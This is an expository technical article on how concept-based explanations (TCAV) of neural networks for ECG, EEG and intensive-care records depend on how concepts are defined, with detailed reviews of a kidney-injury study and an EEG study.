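# Robustness of concept-based explanations to the way concepts are defined in clinical time series

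## How TCAV works and where the definition of a concept enters

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for explaining a trained neural network in terms of properties people can name. The user picks a concept, such as "epileptic spikes" in a brain recording, and supplies recordings that show it. TCAV then measures how often the network's output for a class such as "abnormal recording" rises when the network's internal state moves towards that concept. The score ranges from 0 to 1.

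Users define a concept by the examples they supply, and two competent users may define it differently. For example, one might collect spikes that a neurologist has marked, while another generates artificial spikes on a computer. Their TCAV scores may differ. This matters in medicine because a clinician who reads that a model relies on spikes cannot tell which kind of spikes the analyst used.

### Clinical time series and the case for concepts

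A clinical time series is a sequence of measurements taken from one patient over time. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the electrical activity of the heart. A standard resting ECG has 12 channels, called leads, and lasts 10 seconds, so at 500 samples per second it contains 60,000 numbers. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain from the scalp. *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data* (Brenner, Knispel and colleagues, 2024) uses one-minute EEG segments with 20 channels at 150 samples per second, or 180,000 numbers each. Intensive-care records are sampled less often but have far more variables. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) represents a patient's history as a sequence of hourly steps, each with 70,770 possible entries (drugs, laboratory results, vital signs),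 only a few of which have a value in any given hour.

The most common way to explain a network on such data is attribution, which gives every input number a weight for its part in the prediction. On an ECG, the weights form a heat map over the trace, but a single sample means very little. Cardiologists read named waves: the P wave (when the atria activate), the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the ventricles activate) and the T wave (when the ventricles recover). Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that two samples of equal height can lie in different waves, and that a map highlighting "sample 137" locates the evidence without expressing its clinical meaning. On a full ECG the weights spread over thousands of points, and according to *UniCoMTE* (2025) readers end up choosing a threshold themselves, which is subjective. Mincu and colleagues raise a similar objection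 for hospital records, where an infection shows in several measurements together and a ranking of single features may never reveal it.

Attribution maps are also unstable. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 attribution methods on networks they had trained using a collection of 873,710 ECGs. Maps from different families of methods correlated poorly. When the team retrained the same architecture from another random start, the average correlation between a method's two maps ranged from 0.82 for the most stable method to 0.29 for the least stable. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), clinicians tend to find the maps "somewhat helpful", more as reassurance than as a reason to manage a patient differently.

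This evidence shows that single input points are poor units of explanation for a signal, but it does not show that concepts do better. Other units are possible, and Menadjiev and colleagues keep attribution but apply it to whole waves. A concept score is easier to read than a heat map, but somebody has to choose the examples first, and that choice adds a source of variation that heat maps do not have.

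### The procedure

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the TCAV paper by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2017 and was published in 2018. Its standard example is an image classifier, with "zebra" as the class and "stripes" as the concept. The steps are the same for an EEG.

The analyst begins with a set of recordings that show the concept, called concept examples, and a set of comparison examples to contrast them with. The literature also calls the comparison examples random, negative or control examples. Both sets can be small and need not come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues experimented with 30 images from a search engine, and Brenner and colleagues used 75 recordings per concept, a third of which they held back for checking.

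Next the analyst feeds both sets through the trained network, which stays fixed throughout, and reads off the activations at one layer. A network transforms its input in stages, called layers, and the activations are the list of numbers that a stage passes on. Write f(x) for the activations of an input x at the chosen layer, and h for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the output for the class of interest. (The output here is usually the logit, the raw class score before its conversion into a probability.)

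The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of the concept examples from those of the comparison examples. Such a classifier places a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept side. Several classifiers will do. Support vector machines and logistic regression are the usual ones, and the simplest recipe just subtracts the average comparison activation from the average concept activation. For that recipe Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, give the expected result in one line:

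expected CAV = μ(concept) − μ(comparison)

where μ is the mean activation of each population. The two means enter on equal terms. If an analyst swaps the comparison examples for others with a different mean, the CAV moves, even though every concept example has stayed where it was.

With the CAV v in hand, the analyst takes inputs of the class under study, for instance abnormal EEGs, and computes a sensitivity for each:

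S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h(f(x)) gives the rate at which the class output changes with each activation. Its dot product with v, S(x), is the rate of change along the CAV. A positive S(x) means that moving this recording's activations slightly towards the concept would increase the output for "abnormal". It does not mean that the recording contains the concept. Mincu and colleagues measure the concept's presence separately, by how well the activations, or their change over time, align with the CAV.

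The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) takes a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 that it pushes them away, and a score around 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a class in which every input has a minute positive sensitivity scores 1, as does one in which every sensitivity is large and positive. A score of 0.9 for spikes and 0.6 for some slow rhythm therefore does not mean that spikes are 1.5 times as important. Kim and colleagues knew that the score ignores magnitudes and remarked that one could use them instead.

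Any two sets of recordings yield a CAV, including two random ones, so the procedure ends with a significance test. Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of comparison examples, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5. Another version compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one random batch from another. Brenner and colleagues use this version with 100 resamplings, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses it too. Both versions guard against results that arise by chance from the choice of examples, but not against a confound, a property that happens to accompany the concept in the examples. If all the spike recordings came from one hospital with a noisy amplifier, a CAV that really points towards amplifier noise could pass the test, because the noise would be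 there in every run.

The choice of layer affects which values the score can take. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that if the rest of the network after the layer is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant, as is common just before the output), the gradient is the same for every input. All sensitivities are then equal, and the score can only be 0 or 1. An average score of 0.8 over many runs at such a layer is therefore the share of runs in which the sensitivity was positive, not the share of patients.

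TCAV is in everyday use and still being revised eight years after its publication. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) includes it in a software toolkit for ECG models, with concepts taken from diagnostic labels such as atrial fibrillation. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity close to zero counts as roughly one half. Aslam and colleagues reduce the computation required and trace much of the variation in scores to the choice of linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau work out how many comparison examples are needed for a stable CAV. All of this work improves the steps after the analyst has chosen the source of the examples.

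### Separability and relative TCAV

The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is the concept's separability in that layer. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues explain that separability indicates whether the network encodes the concept, while sensitivity, which the score measures, indicates whether the network uses it. A network might clearly encode a patient's sex in its activations, for example, but hardly use it when classifying the EEG.

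Low separability is a warning, since a classifier that cannot find the concept cannot give a meaningful direction. Mincu and colleagues accept a concept as encoded only if the classifier clearly beats the results of 1,000 random shufflings of the labels. High separability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier may have learned things that usually appear with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, using 148 kinds of object in photographs. For horses, for example, they trained a classifier, collected horse-free pictures that it mistook for pictures of horses, and trained a second classifier with those pictures in place of the horses. The second classifiers had never seen the object, yet their accuracy averaged 74 per cent, against 81 per cent for the ordinary ones. The two directions were also similar, with a mean cosine of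 0.62 (the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular). Much of what an ordinary classifier learns is therefore what usually surrounds the object, such as the field, fence or rider in pictures of horses. The experiment used images, but the same reasoning applies to time series, where a spike also usually occurs alongside other patterns.

Kim and colleagues proposed relative TCAV for concepts that resemble one another. The analyst contrasts the concept with other named concepts instead of random examples, such as brown hair with black hair, or stripes with a mixture of dots and meshes. Brenner and colleagues suggest that this may suit biosignals better than the standard form. Image researchers can draw random pictures from a huge and varied supply, but no comparable collection of signals exists, and realistic random physiological signals are hard to simulate.

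However, this score measures something narrower. With only two concepts, swapping their roles reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.8 for one means a score of 0.2 for the other (leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero). The second score therefore adds no information, and the pair cannot show, for example, that both concepts push towards the class, one more strongly than the other.

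### The choices that make up a definition

An analyst who defines a concept for TCAV makes three choices, often without listing them.

One choice in defining a concept is where its examples come from. The procedure that produces them is called the concept generation strategy. Brenner and colleagues use excerpts labelled by specialists, real EEGs filtered to one frequency band, simulated waves, and groups based on the age and sex in the file header. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, use labelled EEG datasets and concepts tied to anatomical regions. Mincu and colleagues write rules that pick out certain clinical events in patient records. These strategies differ in more than quality, because two sets of examples can both deserve the name "theta rhythm" and still have few confounds in common. A simulated theta wave, between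 4 and 7 cycles per second, contains that rhythm and some added noise, while theta activity in a real patient often comes with drowsiness and its other effects on the EEG.

Defining a concept in a time series also requires choosing a time window. A photograph shows stripes all at once, but a spike lasts a fraction of a second in a recording that may last many minutes, and a failing kidney declines over hours or days. Researchers have to decide where an example begins and ends, and which of the network's successive internal states to keep. Mincu and colleagues fix a start and an end for each concept and then try several ways of using the activations in between.

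The choice of comparison examples completes the definition of a concept. Brenner and colleagues used randomly selected EEGs, one per patient, from patients outside the dataset used to train and test the model. Nicolson and colleagues found that this choice can matter a great deal when they examined a network for skin cancer. The classifiers for the medical concepts performed poorly with random images as comparison examples, so the team switched to images that experts had labelled as lacking the relevant feature. The classifiers became more accurate, but the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were now more similar to each other than to the other CAVs, probably because they shared a comparison set. The team concluded that neither set of scores for the medical concepts was fit to interpret.

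Scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the definition, and a fair comparison has to keep these apart.

- The layer: the same examples, read off at another stage of the network. In a test on synthetic images, Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, although the classifiers exceeded 93 per cent accuracy at every layer.
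- A redraw: newly sampled examples from the same sources, with the same trained network. This adds sampling noise, which more examples reduce for the CAV but, as Wenkmann and Garreau show, not always for the score.
- A retrained model: the same architecture and data with a different random seed. This is a different network, and it may really have learned something different.

An analyst who replaces expert-labelled spikes with simulated ones changes the definition of the concept, but also necessarily draws a new sample of examples. A gap of, for example, 0.2 between the two TCAV scores is therefore hard to attribute to the definition without knowing how much the scores would differ between two samples of expert-labelled spikes.

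### Four levels of agreement

Two definitions of a concept can agree in one respect and differ in another, so a claim that results are "consistent" is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which they agree.

One can compare two strategies for defining a concept by the directions of their CAVs, usually using the cosine. This works only within one layer of one network, because the axes of different layers, or of separately trained networks, do not correspond. One can also check whether the two sensitivities have the same sign for each recording, compare the two scores, which are fractions, or check whether both strategies rank several concepts in the same order.

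A small example shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose a layer has two activations and a class has four inputs. A, B and C are CAVs of length 1 for the same concept under three definitions. The table below gives the gradient for each input, with the sensitivities in the last three columns.

| Input | Gradient | A = (1, 0) | B = (0.6, 0.8) | C = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
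| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0.2, 1) | 0.20 | 0.92 | −0.44 |
| 4 | (−0.3, 1) | −0.30 | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same score, 0.75, but their cosine is only 0.6 and they give opposite results for half the inputs. Under A, the concept pushes input 2 towards the class and input 4 away from it. Under B, it pushes input 2 away and input 4 towards the class. These differences cancel in the count, so the scores match. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement between the scores of two layers as one minus the absolute difference, averaged over concepts. For A and B, that measure would be 1, meaning perfect agreement.

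C is closer to A than B is, with a cosine of 0.8, and disagrees with A only on input 3. No opposite disagreement cancels this one, so the score drops to 0.5, which normally means "no consistent effect". CAVs with equal scores can therefore point in different directions, and a CAV closer to A can have a score further from A's. The gradient of input 3 is about 79 degrees from A, so a modest turn of the CAV away from that gradient flips the sign of the directional derivative. How much a change of definition moves the score depends on how many inputs have gradients nearly at right angles to the CAV, which the cosine between two CAVs does not measure.

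*α-TCAV* smooths the count by passing each sensitivity through the cumulative normal curve before averaging, but this does not remove the problem. When the curve's steepness parameter is 1, A scores 0.62, B 0.66 and C 0.53. A and B still have similar scores even though they differ on inputs 2 and 4.

If two concept directions are identical, their sensitivities and scores are identical too. If the scores differ, the sensitivities of some inputs have changed sign, and the share of inputs affected is at least as large as the gap between the scores. Identical scores, however, do not guarantee identical sensitivities or directions. This is a problem because studies usually report the score.

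The ranking of concepts can stay the same even when their scores change. Suppose that one strategy gives spikes 0.9, theta rhythm 0.7 and patient sex 0.5, and another gives 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. The order is the same under both, and for many clinical purposes the reader mainly needs the order. Brenner and colleagues also observe that a single score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. But when two concepts score 0.71 and 0.70, a shift too small to matter at any other level can reverse their order.

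## Kidney injury in intensive care: one concept, three ways of using the time window

Mincu and colleagues applied TCAV to health records in a December 2020 preprint, presented at a conference the following April. Their network was recurrent, meaning it reads a record hour by hour and carries forward information from earlier hours, so its activations change every hour. A five-day admission gives 120 sets of activations per layer, and building a CAV for "kidney injury" requires choosing which of them to use.

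The network predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that raises blood levels of the waste product creatinine. Ordinary attribution methods gave odd results. Blanking out inputs one at a time ranked a warming blanket as the most important feature, while gradients ranked a vitamin capsule for kidney patients first. The two methods' lists of top 15 features shared little beyond blood tests of kidney function.

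### A concept with a start and an end

In this work, a concept is a trajectory, a stretch of a patient's record from t_start to t_end during which something clinically recognisable happens. The comparison examples, called controls, are stretches in which it does not happen. The team built the CAV in three ways.

- The **end-point CAV** uses only the activations at t_end, on the assumption that the final state sums up the trajectory.
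- The **window CAV** uses activations from the whole stretch, each time step serving as a separate training example. For the hospital data the team took about ten steps per patient.
- The **difference CAV** subtracts the activations at t_start from those at t_end, on the assumption that the concept lies in the change.

The simplest recipe for a CAV, the difference of two means, makes the relation between them clear. Write c for the mean activation of the concept group and k for that of the controls:

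end-point CAV = c(end) − k(end)

window CAV = average of c(t) − k(t) over the window

difference CAV = [c(end) − k(end)] − [c(start) − k(start)]

The difference CAV is thus the end-point CAV minus whatever already separated the two groups at the start. If the concept patients were frailer all along, their frailty affects the end-point and window CAVs but not the difference CAV.

Suppose one activation tracks the current state of the kidneys and another tracks frailty. The controls stay at (0, 0), while the concept group moves steadily from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The end-point CAV is then (2, 1), the window CAV (1, 1) and the difference CAV (2, 0). Although they come from the same patients, the window and difference CAVs have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. For an input with gradient (1, −1.5), the end-point and difference CAVs give a positive sensitivity, while the window CAV gives a negative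 one. A logistic regression would not follow these formulas exactly, but it could still learn the same difference in frailty.

### Presence and sensitivity

Mincu and colleagues compute two quantities for every hour of a record. Concept presence, abbreviated tCA, measures how well the activations line up with the CAV:

tCA(t) = a(t) · v / |a(t)|

Here a(t) is the list of activations at hour t and v is the CAV, scaled to length 1. In their experiments, they replaced a(t) with the change a(t) − a(t − dt) over a fixed lag dt, so a positive score means the patient's state is moving towards the concept. The team points out that this version gives little information once the concept stops changing. With a lag of 24 hours, a patient whose kidneys failed three days ago and have stayed bad may score no higher than a healthy one.

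Conceptual sensitivity (CS) is the sensitivity S(x) from the previous section, computed at each time step. The team used the gradient of the predicted probability p instead of the logit, which multiplies every sensitivity by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.02 or 0.98. The signs stay the same, and so would a TCAV score, but the sizes shrink as p approaches 0 or 1. The team suggests that both measures may work best at the moment of an alert, when the predicted risk crosses a threshold.

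### Synthetic series with known effects

No one knows for certain what a network trained on real patients relies on, so the team first generated 10,000 artificial series for which they did know. Each series had 100 time steps and ten noisy channels. Concept C1, when present, adds a sine wave to five of the channels from a random moment onwards, and C2 does the same to the other five. C1 determines the label y1 and C2 determines y2, so a faithful explanation of y2 should give weight to C2 and none to C1. A network with three recurrent layers reached 95 per cent accuracy on 1,000 test series.

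The team set t_start at the moment the sine wave appears and t_end 25 steps later. On held-out examples, the end-point classifiers were 85 to 95 per cent accurate, depending on concept and layer, and the window classifiers 89 to 93 per cent. The difference classifiers were only 70 to 76 per cent accurate, probably partly because subtracting two noisy activations adds up their noise. The main text describes the CAVs from all three strategies as significant, but the supplement marks three of the six difference CAVs as non-significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

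With the window CAV, both measures gave the expected results. Presence was negative before the sine wave and rose sharply when it appeared. For y2, the sensitivities to C1 stayed close to zero, while those to C2 did not. The study covers the other two strategies in one sentence, without figures, which states that all the strategies gave similar CS and tCA scores. That sentence is the study's only direct evidence that scores stay similar when the strategy changes.

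It is also an easy case because the sine wave switches on at full strength and stays on. The end of the window therefore looks much like its middle, and the change from start to end is just the concept appearing. Kidneys, by contrast, fail gradually and at different speeds in different patients.

### Kidney injury in MIMIC-III

The team used the records of 47,296 adult patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records. At each hour, their network predicted whether kidney injury of any severity would occur within the next 48 hours. It reached an AUROC of 0.798, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was respectable in 2020, when the team could cite 0.74 for a 24-hour prediction at other hospitals. Today the model is of interest mainly for its use in the experiment.

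The team defined the kidney-injury concept using admissions in which a patient had normal kidney function and later reached the second of three stages in KDIGO, the standard international classification. For these patients, t_end was the hour they reached stage 2. Controls had no recorded kidney injury and at least one normal creatinine result, and their t_end was a random hour. The concept is nearly the same as the label the network had learned to predict. The team intended this overlap as a sanity check, since a method that missed this concept would be of no use for subtler ones.

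Patients who develop kidney injury also tend to differ from other patients in age and length of stay, and a classifier could learn those differences instead of the injury. The team therefore matched the groups on age, sex, length of admission, time from admission to t_end, and death in hospital. They put these variables on a common scale and used an assignment algorithm to choose the controls that minimized the total distance between the groups. This matching is part of the concept's definition because it determines which differences the CAV can still contain. It cannot remove differences in variables left off this list, and the team warns that an overlooked confound could still produce a significant CAV. Matching on death also has a drawback, because kidney injury can contribute to a death, so controls who died as often were probably very ill in some other way.

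The supplement gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on held-out examples. It includes a second concept, exposure to NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that can harm the kidneys.

| Concept and strategy | Examples (concept / control) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, end point | 81 / 80 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 80.8 |
| Kidney injury, last 12 hours | 317 / 306 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 75.6 |
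| Kidney injury, last 24 hours | 599 / 572 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| Kidney injury, difference | 81 / 80 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 75.0 |
| NSAIDs, last 24 hours | 480 / 472 | 79.6 | 66.5 | 60.3 |
| NSAIDs, from drug to injury | 503 / 470 | 82.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| NSAIDs, difference | 65 / 65 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 67.9 |

For kidney injury, the end-point CAV separated the groups best in every layer, but the ranking changed when Mincu and colleagues applied the classifiers to new patients at all hours of the admission. In patients with kidney injury, the end-point classifier recognised the concept in only about 30 per cent of hours and the difference classifier in about 40 per cent. The window classifiers performed better, and the team concluded that the end-point and difference classifiers were probably overfitting to the final hour.

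The low figures may also reflect how the hospital data were labelled. In the synthetic test, the team knew when the concept was present and labelled each time step accordingly. They did not know this for the hospital data, so they labelled every hour of an injured patient's admission as showing the concept. But by their own rule these patients began with normal kidneys, so a CAV that recognised established injury perfectly would be marked wrong for all the earlier hours. The end-point CAV may therefore represent "the kidneys are injured now" and the window CAV something broader, such as "this patient is heading for injury". Either could reasonably be called "kidney injury". The window classifier also had about seven times as many training examples, though from the same patients, which may explain part of its advantage.

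The team used only the 24-hour window CAV in its later analysis. With it, presence rose over the 48 hours before the injury, and every sensitivity they examined was positive, which corresponds to a TCAV score of 1. For the end-point and difference CAVs, the supplement gives classifier accuracy but not presence or sensitivity. It is therefore unknown whether the three strategies would have given the same scores on real patients, even for a concept this close to the label.

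### Painkillers, antibiotics and sex

The concept examples for NSAIDs were admissions in which a patient with normal kidneys received an NSAID and then developed kidney injury. The controls also went from normal kidneys to injury, but without the drug. This is relative TCAV, and its advantage is that kidney injury itself cannot separate the groups. The team built no end-point CAV because both groups end in the same state. The records do not show whether the drug caused the injury.

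Separability falls steeply with depth here, from 80 to 60 per cent for the 24-hour window. The prescription is one of the network's inputs, so the first layer may carry it almost unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes a similar progression in a newer model of clinical records, from detectors of single entries at the bottom to distributed clinical concepts at layer 6. The sensitivities for NSAIDs were small and showed no clear pattern. Mincu and colleagues could not tell whether the CAV missed the right direction or the drugs hardly affected the predictions.

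The team used antibiotics as a stand-in for bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis and so to kidney injury. They built only the 24-hour window CAV, with accuracies of 61 to 65 per cent, and found that it influenced the predictions. In one patient they examined closely, the concept's presence rose near the kidney injury and not when the antibiotics were given. They took this as a sign that the CAV captures a clinical course instead of detecting a drug. But the same pattern would appear if the CAV followed general deterioration and had little to do with infection.

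For sex, Mincu and colleagues compared women and men who developed kidney injury, using three different windows. None gave a significant CAV, and the accuracies in the supplement were between 49 and 52 per cent, at chance level. Sex was not among the inputs, and the network performed about equally well for women and men. They do not conclude that the network ignores sex, because the patients may have been too varied, or the windows may have missed the hours in which the sexes differ.

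The classifier's straight boundary may also have been unsuitable. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If the four classes sit at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one class from the rest. No straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones, even though the network keeps the four classes well apart. The paper therefore uses a classifier with a curved boundary, which defines a region instead of a direction. If a layer placed older women near younger men, a linear classifier could score 50 per cent on sex while a curved one did well.

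TCAV can also find that a concept is significant when the network does not rely on it. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where colour was irrelevant. The network made no mistakes on the test images, yet TCAV found that colour had a significant influence in two of the three layers. They proposed a score that also accounts for how far an input has moved along the CAV from a neutral baseline, and this score separated relevant from irrelevant concepts better. A significant TCAV result for antibiotics is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the model uses that concept.

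### Tuning a definition until it works

Mincu and colleagues name confirmation bias as a further risk, because a user might keep adjusting the construction of the CAV until the expected concept appears. For kidney injury, they tried four constructions at three layers, which makes 12 combinations. If a concept were absent and the 12 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. The tests share patients, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is well above 5 per cent. The team's label-shuffling tests guard against false positives in each attempt separately, but not across the whole search.

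For kidney injury, all 12 classifiers were significant, and the team chose among them by accuracy across time steps, not by the sensitivity they hoped to find. One of their checks even points to robustness, since three methods of sampling hours within the window made no significant difference to the results. The harder case is a concept like NSAIDs, where the signal is weak and the user already believes it should be there.

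The paper also leaves small ambiguities in its concept definitions. The main text starts the difference CAV for kidney injury at admission, while the supplement's table appears to start it 12 hours before the injury. The main text mentions 18 antimicrobial drugs, but the supplement lists 36. Anyone rebuilding these concepts would have to guess which version to use, and could choose the one that gives the better result.

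### Record-based work since then

*Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, a systematic review of 150 models, found that definitions of kidney injury varied widely. In *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for intensive-care models, a patient counts as injured on the second day if creatinine reaches 1.5 times its lowest value on the first, or rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. The definition does not use urine output. A patient whose creatinine rises from 0.8 to 1.2 mg/dL meets it, but would not qualify as a concept example for Mincu and colleagues, because stage 2 requires creatinine to double.

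Much of the newer work uses algorithms to find concepts instead of writing rules by hand. *Temporal Concept Tracing* (Badhon, Bozdag and colleagues, 2025) trains a kidney-injury model that learns its own short temporal patterns, then traces when each becomes critical. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 7,712 features inside a model of disease histories, using baselines conditioned on diagnosis, which are similar to matched controls. Finding concepts this way does not remove confounds, since some of these features turned out to be artefacts of how the data had been recorded.

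*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the time window. Its method breaks a trained network's activations down into 1,280 recurring patterns. Each pattern has a set of clinical variables and up to four time windows, whose position and width the algorithm learns. When the team retrained the whole pipeline, matched patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77 per cent of their variables. These figures measure stability under retraining, not agreement between two definitions of a concept.

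In their ablations, removing the learned windows hardly changed how well the explanations identified the data behind a prediction, but the patterns were no longer confined to particular times. Allowing only one window per pattern made the explanations worse, which suggests that a single stretch of time is too simple for some clinical events. The patterns have no names until a language model labels them from example patients. Four clinicians found a sample of 30 labels plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. When the team removed the labels from the written explanations, the patterns no longer clearly beat ordinary attribution.

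## An EEG transformer: concepts from labelled events and from brain regions

Mincu and colleagues took all their examples from patient records and varied the time window. In one study, Madsen and colleagues took examples both from events that experts had marked in EEG recordings and from short stretches of resting EEG that an algorithm had assigned to a brain region. They describe their 2023 workflows as the first to use TCAV on EEG. Brenner (2023), in *Concept based Interpretability in Electroencephalography Abnormality Detection via Machine Learning*, had presented a similar project at a seminar in March of that year. The full study that grew out of it used the same event labels.

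### A pretrained network without its transformer

BENDR (Kostas, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, 2021) is a network that learns from unlabelled EEG before it is trained for a particular task. It has two stages. The first compresses every 375 milliseconds of signal into a list of 512 numbers. The second is a transformer, a type of network that relates each position in a sequence to all the others. During pretraining, the team hid parts of the compressed signal, and the transformer had to distinguish the right list for each hidden position from 20 wrong ones. The recordings came from more than 10,000 patients of Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia.

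Madsen and colleagues left out the transformer when they adapted BENDR to their tasks, so the network they explain is not a transformer, despite the paper's title. They had some reason to, since the version without the transformer scored best in four of the five tasks that Kostas and colleagues tried, though the confidence intervals overlapped. This version averages the compressed signal over four equal stretches of time and passes the result to a small classifier. Madsen and colleagues applied TCAV at five layers: the encoder (which produces the compressed signal), the encoding augment (which adds information about position), the summariser (which does the averaging), the extended classifier and the classifier.

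They trained two networks this way. One labels 60-second windows as seizure or non-seizure, with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5). The other uses 4-second windows from 105 volunteers who closed their left or right fist, or imagined doing so, and reaches 0.83. The seizure network is wrong about a quarter of the time, so TCAV's findings on it may be a poor guide to what marks a seizure. Pretrained EEG models have since improved, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) applies TCAV to three newer ones.

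### Concepts from labelled events

For the seizure network, the team took five concepts from the hospital's events corpus, which has labels for each channel at one-second resolution, according to *EEGAgent* (2025). Two are types of periodic discharges, which are sharp waves that repeat at fairly regular intervals. "Lateralised" discharges occur over one part of the brain and "generalised" ones over most of it. The other three concepts are spikes, technical artefacts and background. Each example was a 60-second window, to match the classifier's input. For the fist network, the team used 4-second windows of eye movements and of the two fist movements.

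A one-minute window suits periodic discharges much better than spikes. According to the annotation guidelines by Ochal, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus*, a spike event usually lasts no more than a second, while lateralised discharges recur every 0.5 to 3 seconds. A minute of lateralised discharges could contain 20 to 120 of them, but a "spike" window may contain a single spike and 59 seconds of something else. Madsen and colleagues do not explain how they got from one-second labels to one-minute examples.

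Spikes are also scarce. The readme file of the *TUH EEG Event Corpus* lists 518 recordings. Spikes appear in 36 of them, lateralised discharges in 81 and generalised discharges in 79. The background label covers anything that clearly belongs to none of the other classes.

### Concepts from brain regions

The second strategy needs no event labels. Its concepts have the form "alpha activity in the right motor cortex", where alpha is the rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. The team used automatic criteria to remove about 90 per cent of the hospital's 69,652 unlabelled recordings. After checking part of the remainder by eye, they kept about 70 hours of resting-state data from 200 recordings and cut them into 4-second windows.

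They then used source localisation, which estimates which parts of the cortex produced the voltages measured on the scalp. Many arrangements of sources would produce the same voltages, so every such method has to add assumptions. They used eLORETA, which has low spatial resolution, to estimate the average power in five frequency bands in 23 areas of each hemisphere for each window. Since every estimate combines the same 19 channels, the values for the 46 areas cannot vary independently, and neighbouring areas share much of their signal. The team considers the resolution good enough for broad regions.

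Some areas lie nearer the scalp than others or are always more active, so raw power would keep selecting the same ones. The team corrected for this by comparing each area with itself:

deviation = |P − m| / s

P is the area's power in the given window and band, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that power over the whole recording session. For each band, the window's label is the area with the largest deviation.

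The team also considered leaving out the division by s, dividing by m instead of subtracting it, keeping the sign of the difference, and choosing one area across all bands. Combinations of these options give up to 16 variants. When a person moves one hand, alpha activity changes differently in the two hemispheres. The team looked for this known effect in the fist-movement recordings and preferred the formula above on that basis. The fist network learned from the same recordings, and the TCAV analysis then looked for the same difference between the hemispheres.

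This is less circular than it sounds, because the team chose the formula without using the network, and the network's predictions could have turned out not to depend on alpha activity. But the team selected the definition because it showed a left-right difference, so the difference in the TCAV scores is weak evidence that the definition was right.

### The significance test and the sanity checks

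Madsen and colleagues used at most 40 examples and 50 random sets for each concept. The comparison windows came from the resting-state recordings and from unannotated parts of another corpus from the hospital. The usual t-test assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. Theirs clearly were not, so they used the Mann-Whitney test instead, which compares the ranks of the concept's scores with those of scores from random examples.

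The network's design helps explain the odd distribution. Because only a linear layer and the conversion to probabilities follow the extended classifier, the result of Aslam and colleagues implies that each run at the extended classifier gives a score of exactly 0 or 1.

The team also applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests in the experiment. Five concepts at five layers make 25 tests, so an uncorrected p-value had to be below 0.002 to count as significant.

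As a sanity check, they used the fist movements as concepts for the class "left fist". Left-fist recordings had a significant positive influence and right-fist recordings a significant negative one. This test is easy to pass, like the one with the kidney-injury concept in the intensive-care study, but it rules out one confound. All the fist recordings came from volunteers in one dataset, and the comparison windows came from hospital patients, so the linear classifier could have learned only to tell the datasets apart. In that case, both concepts would have pushed the output in the same direction.

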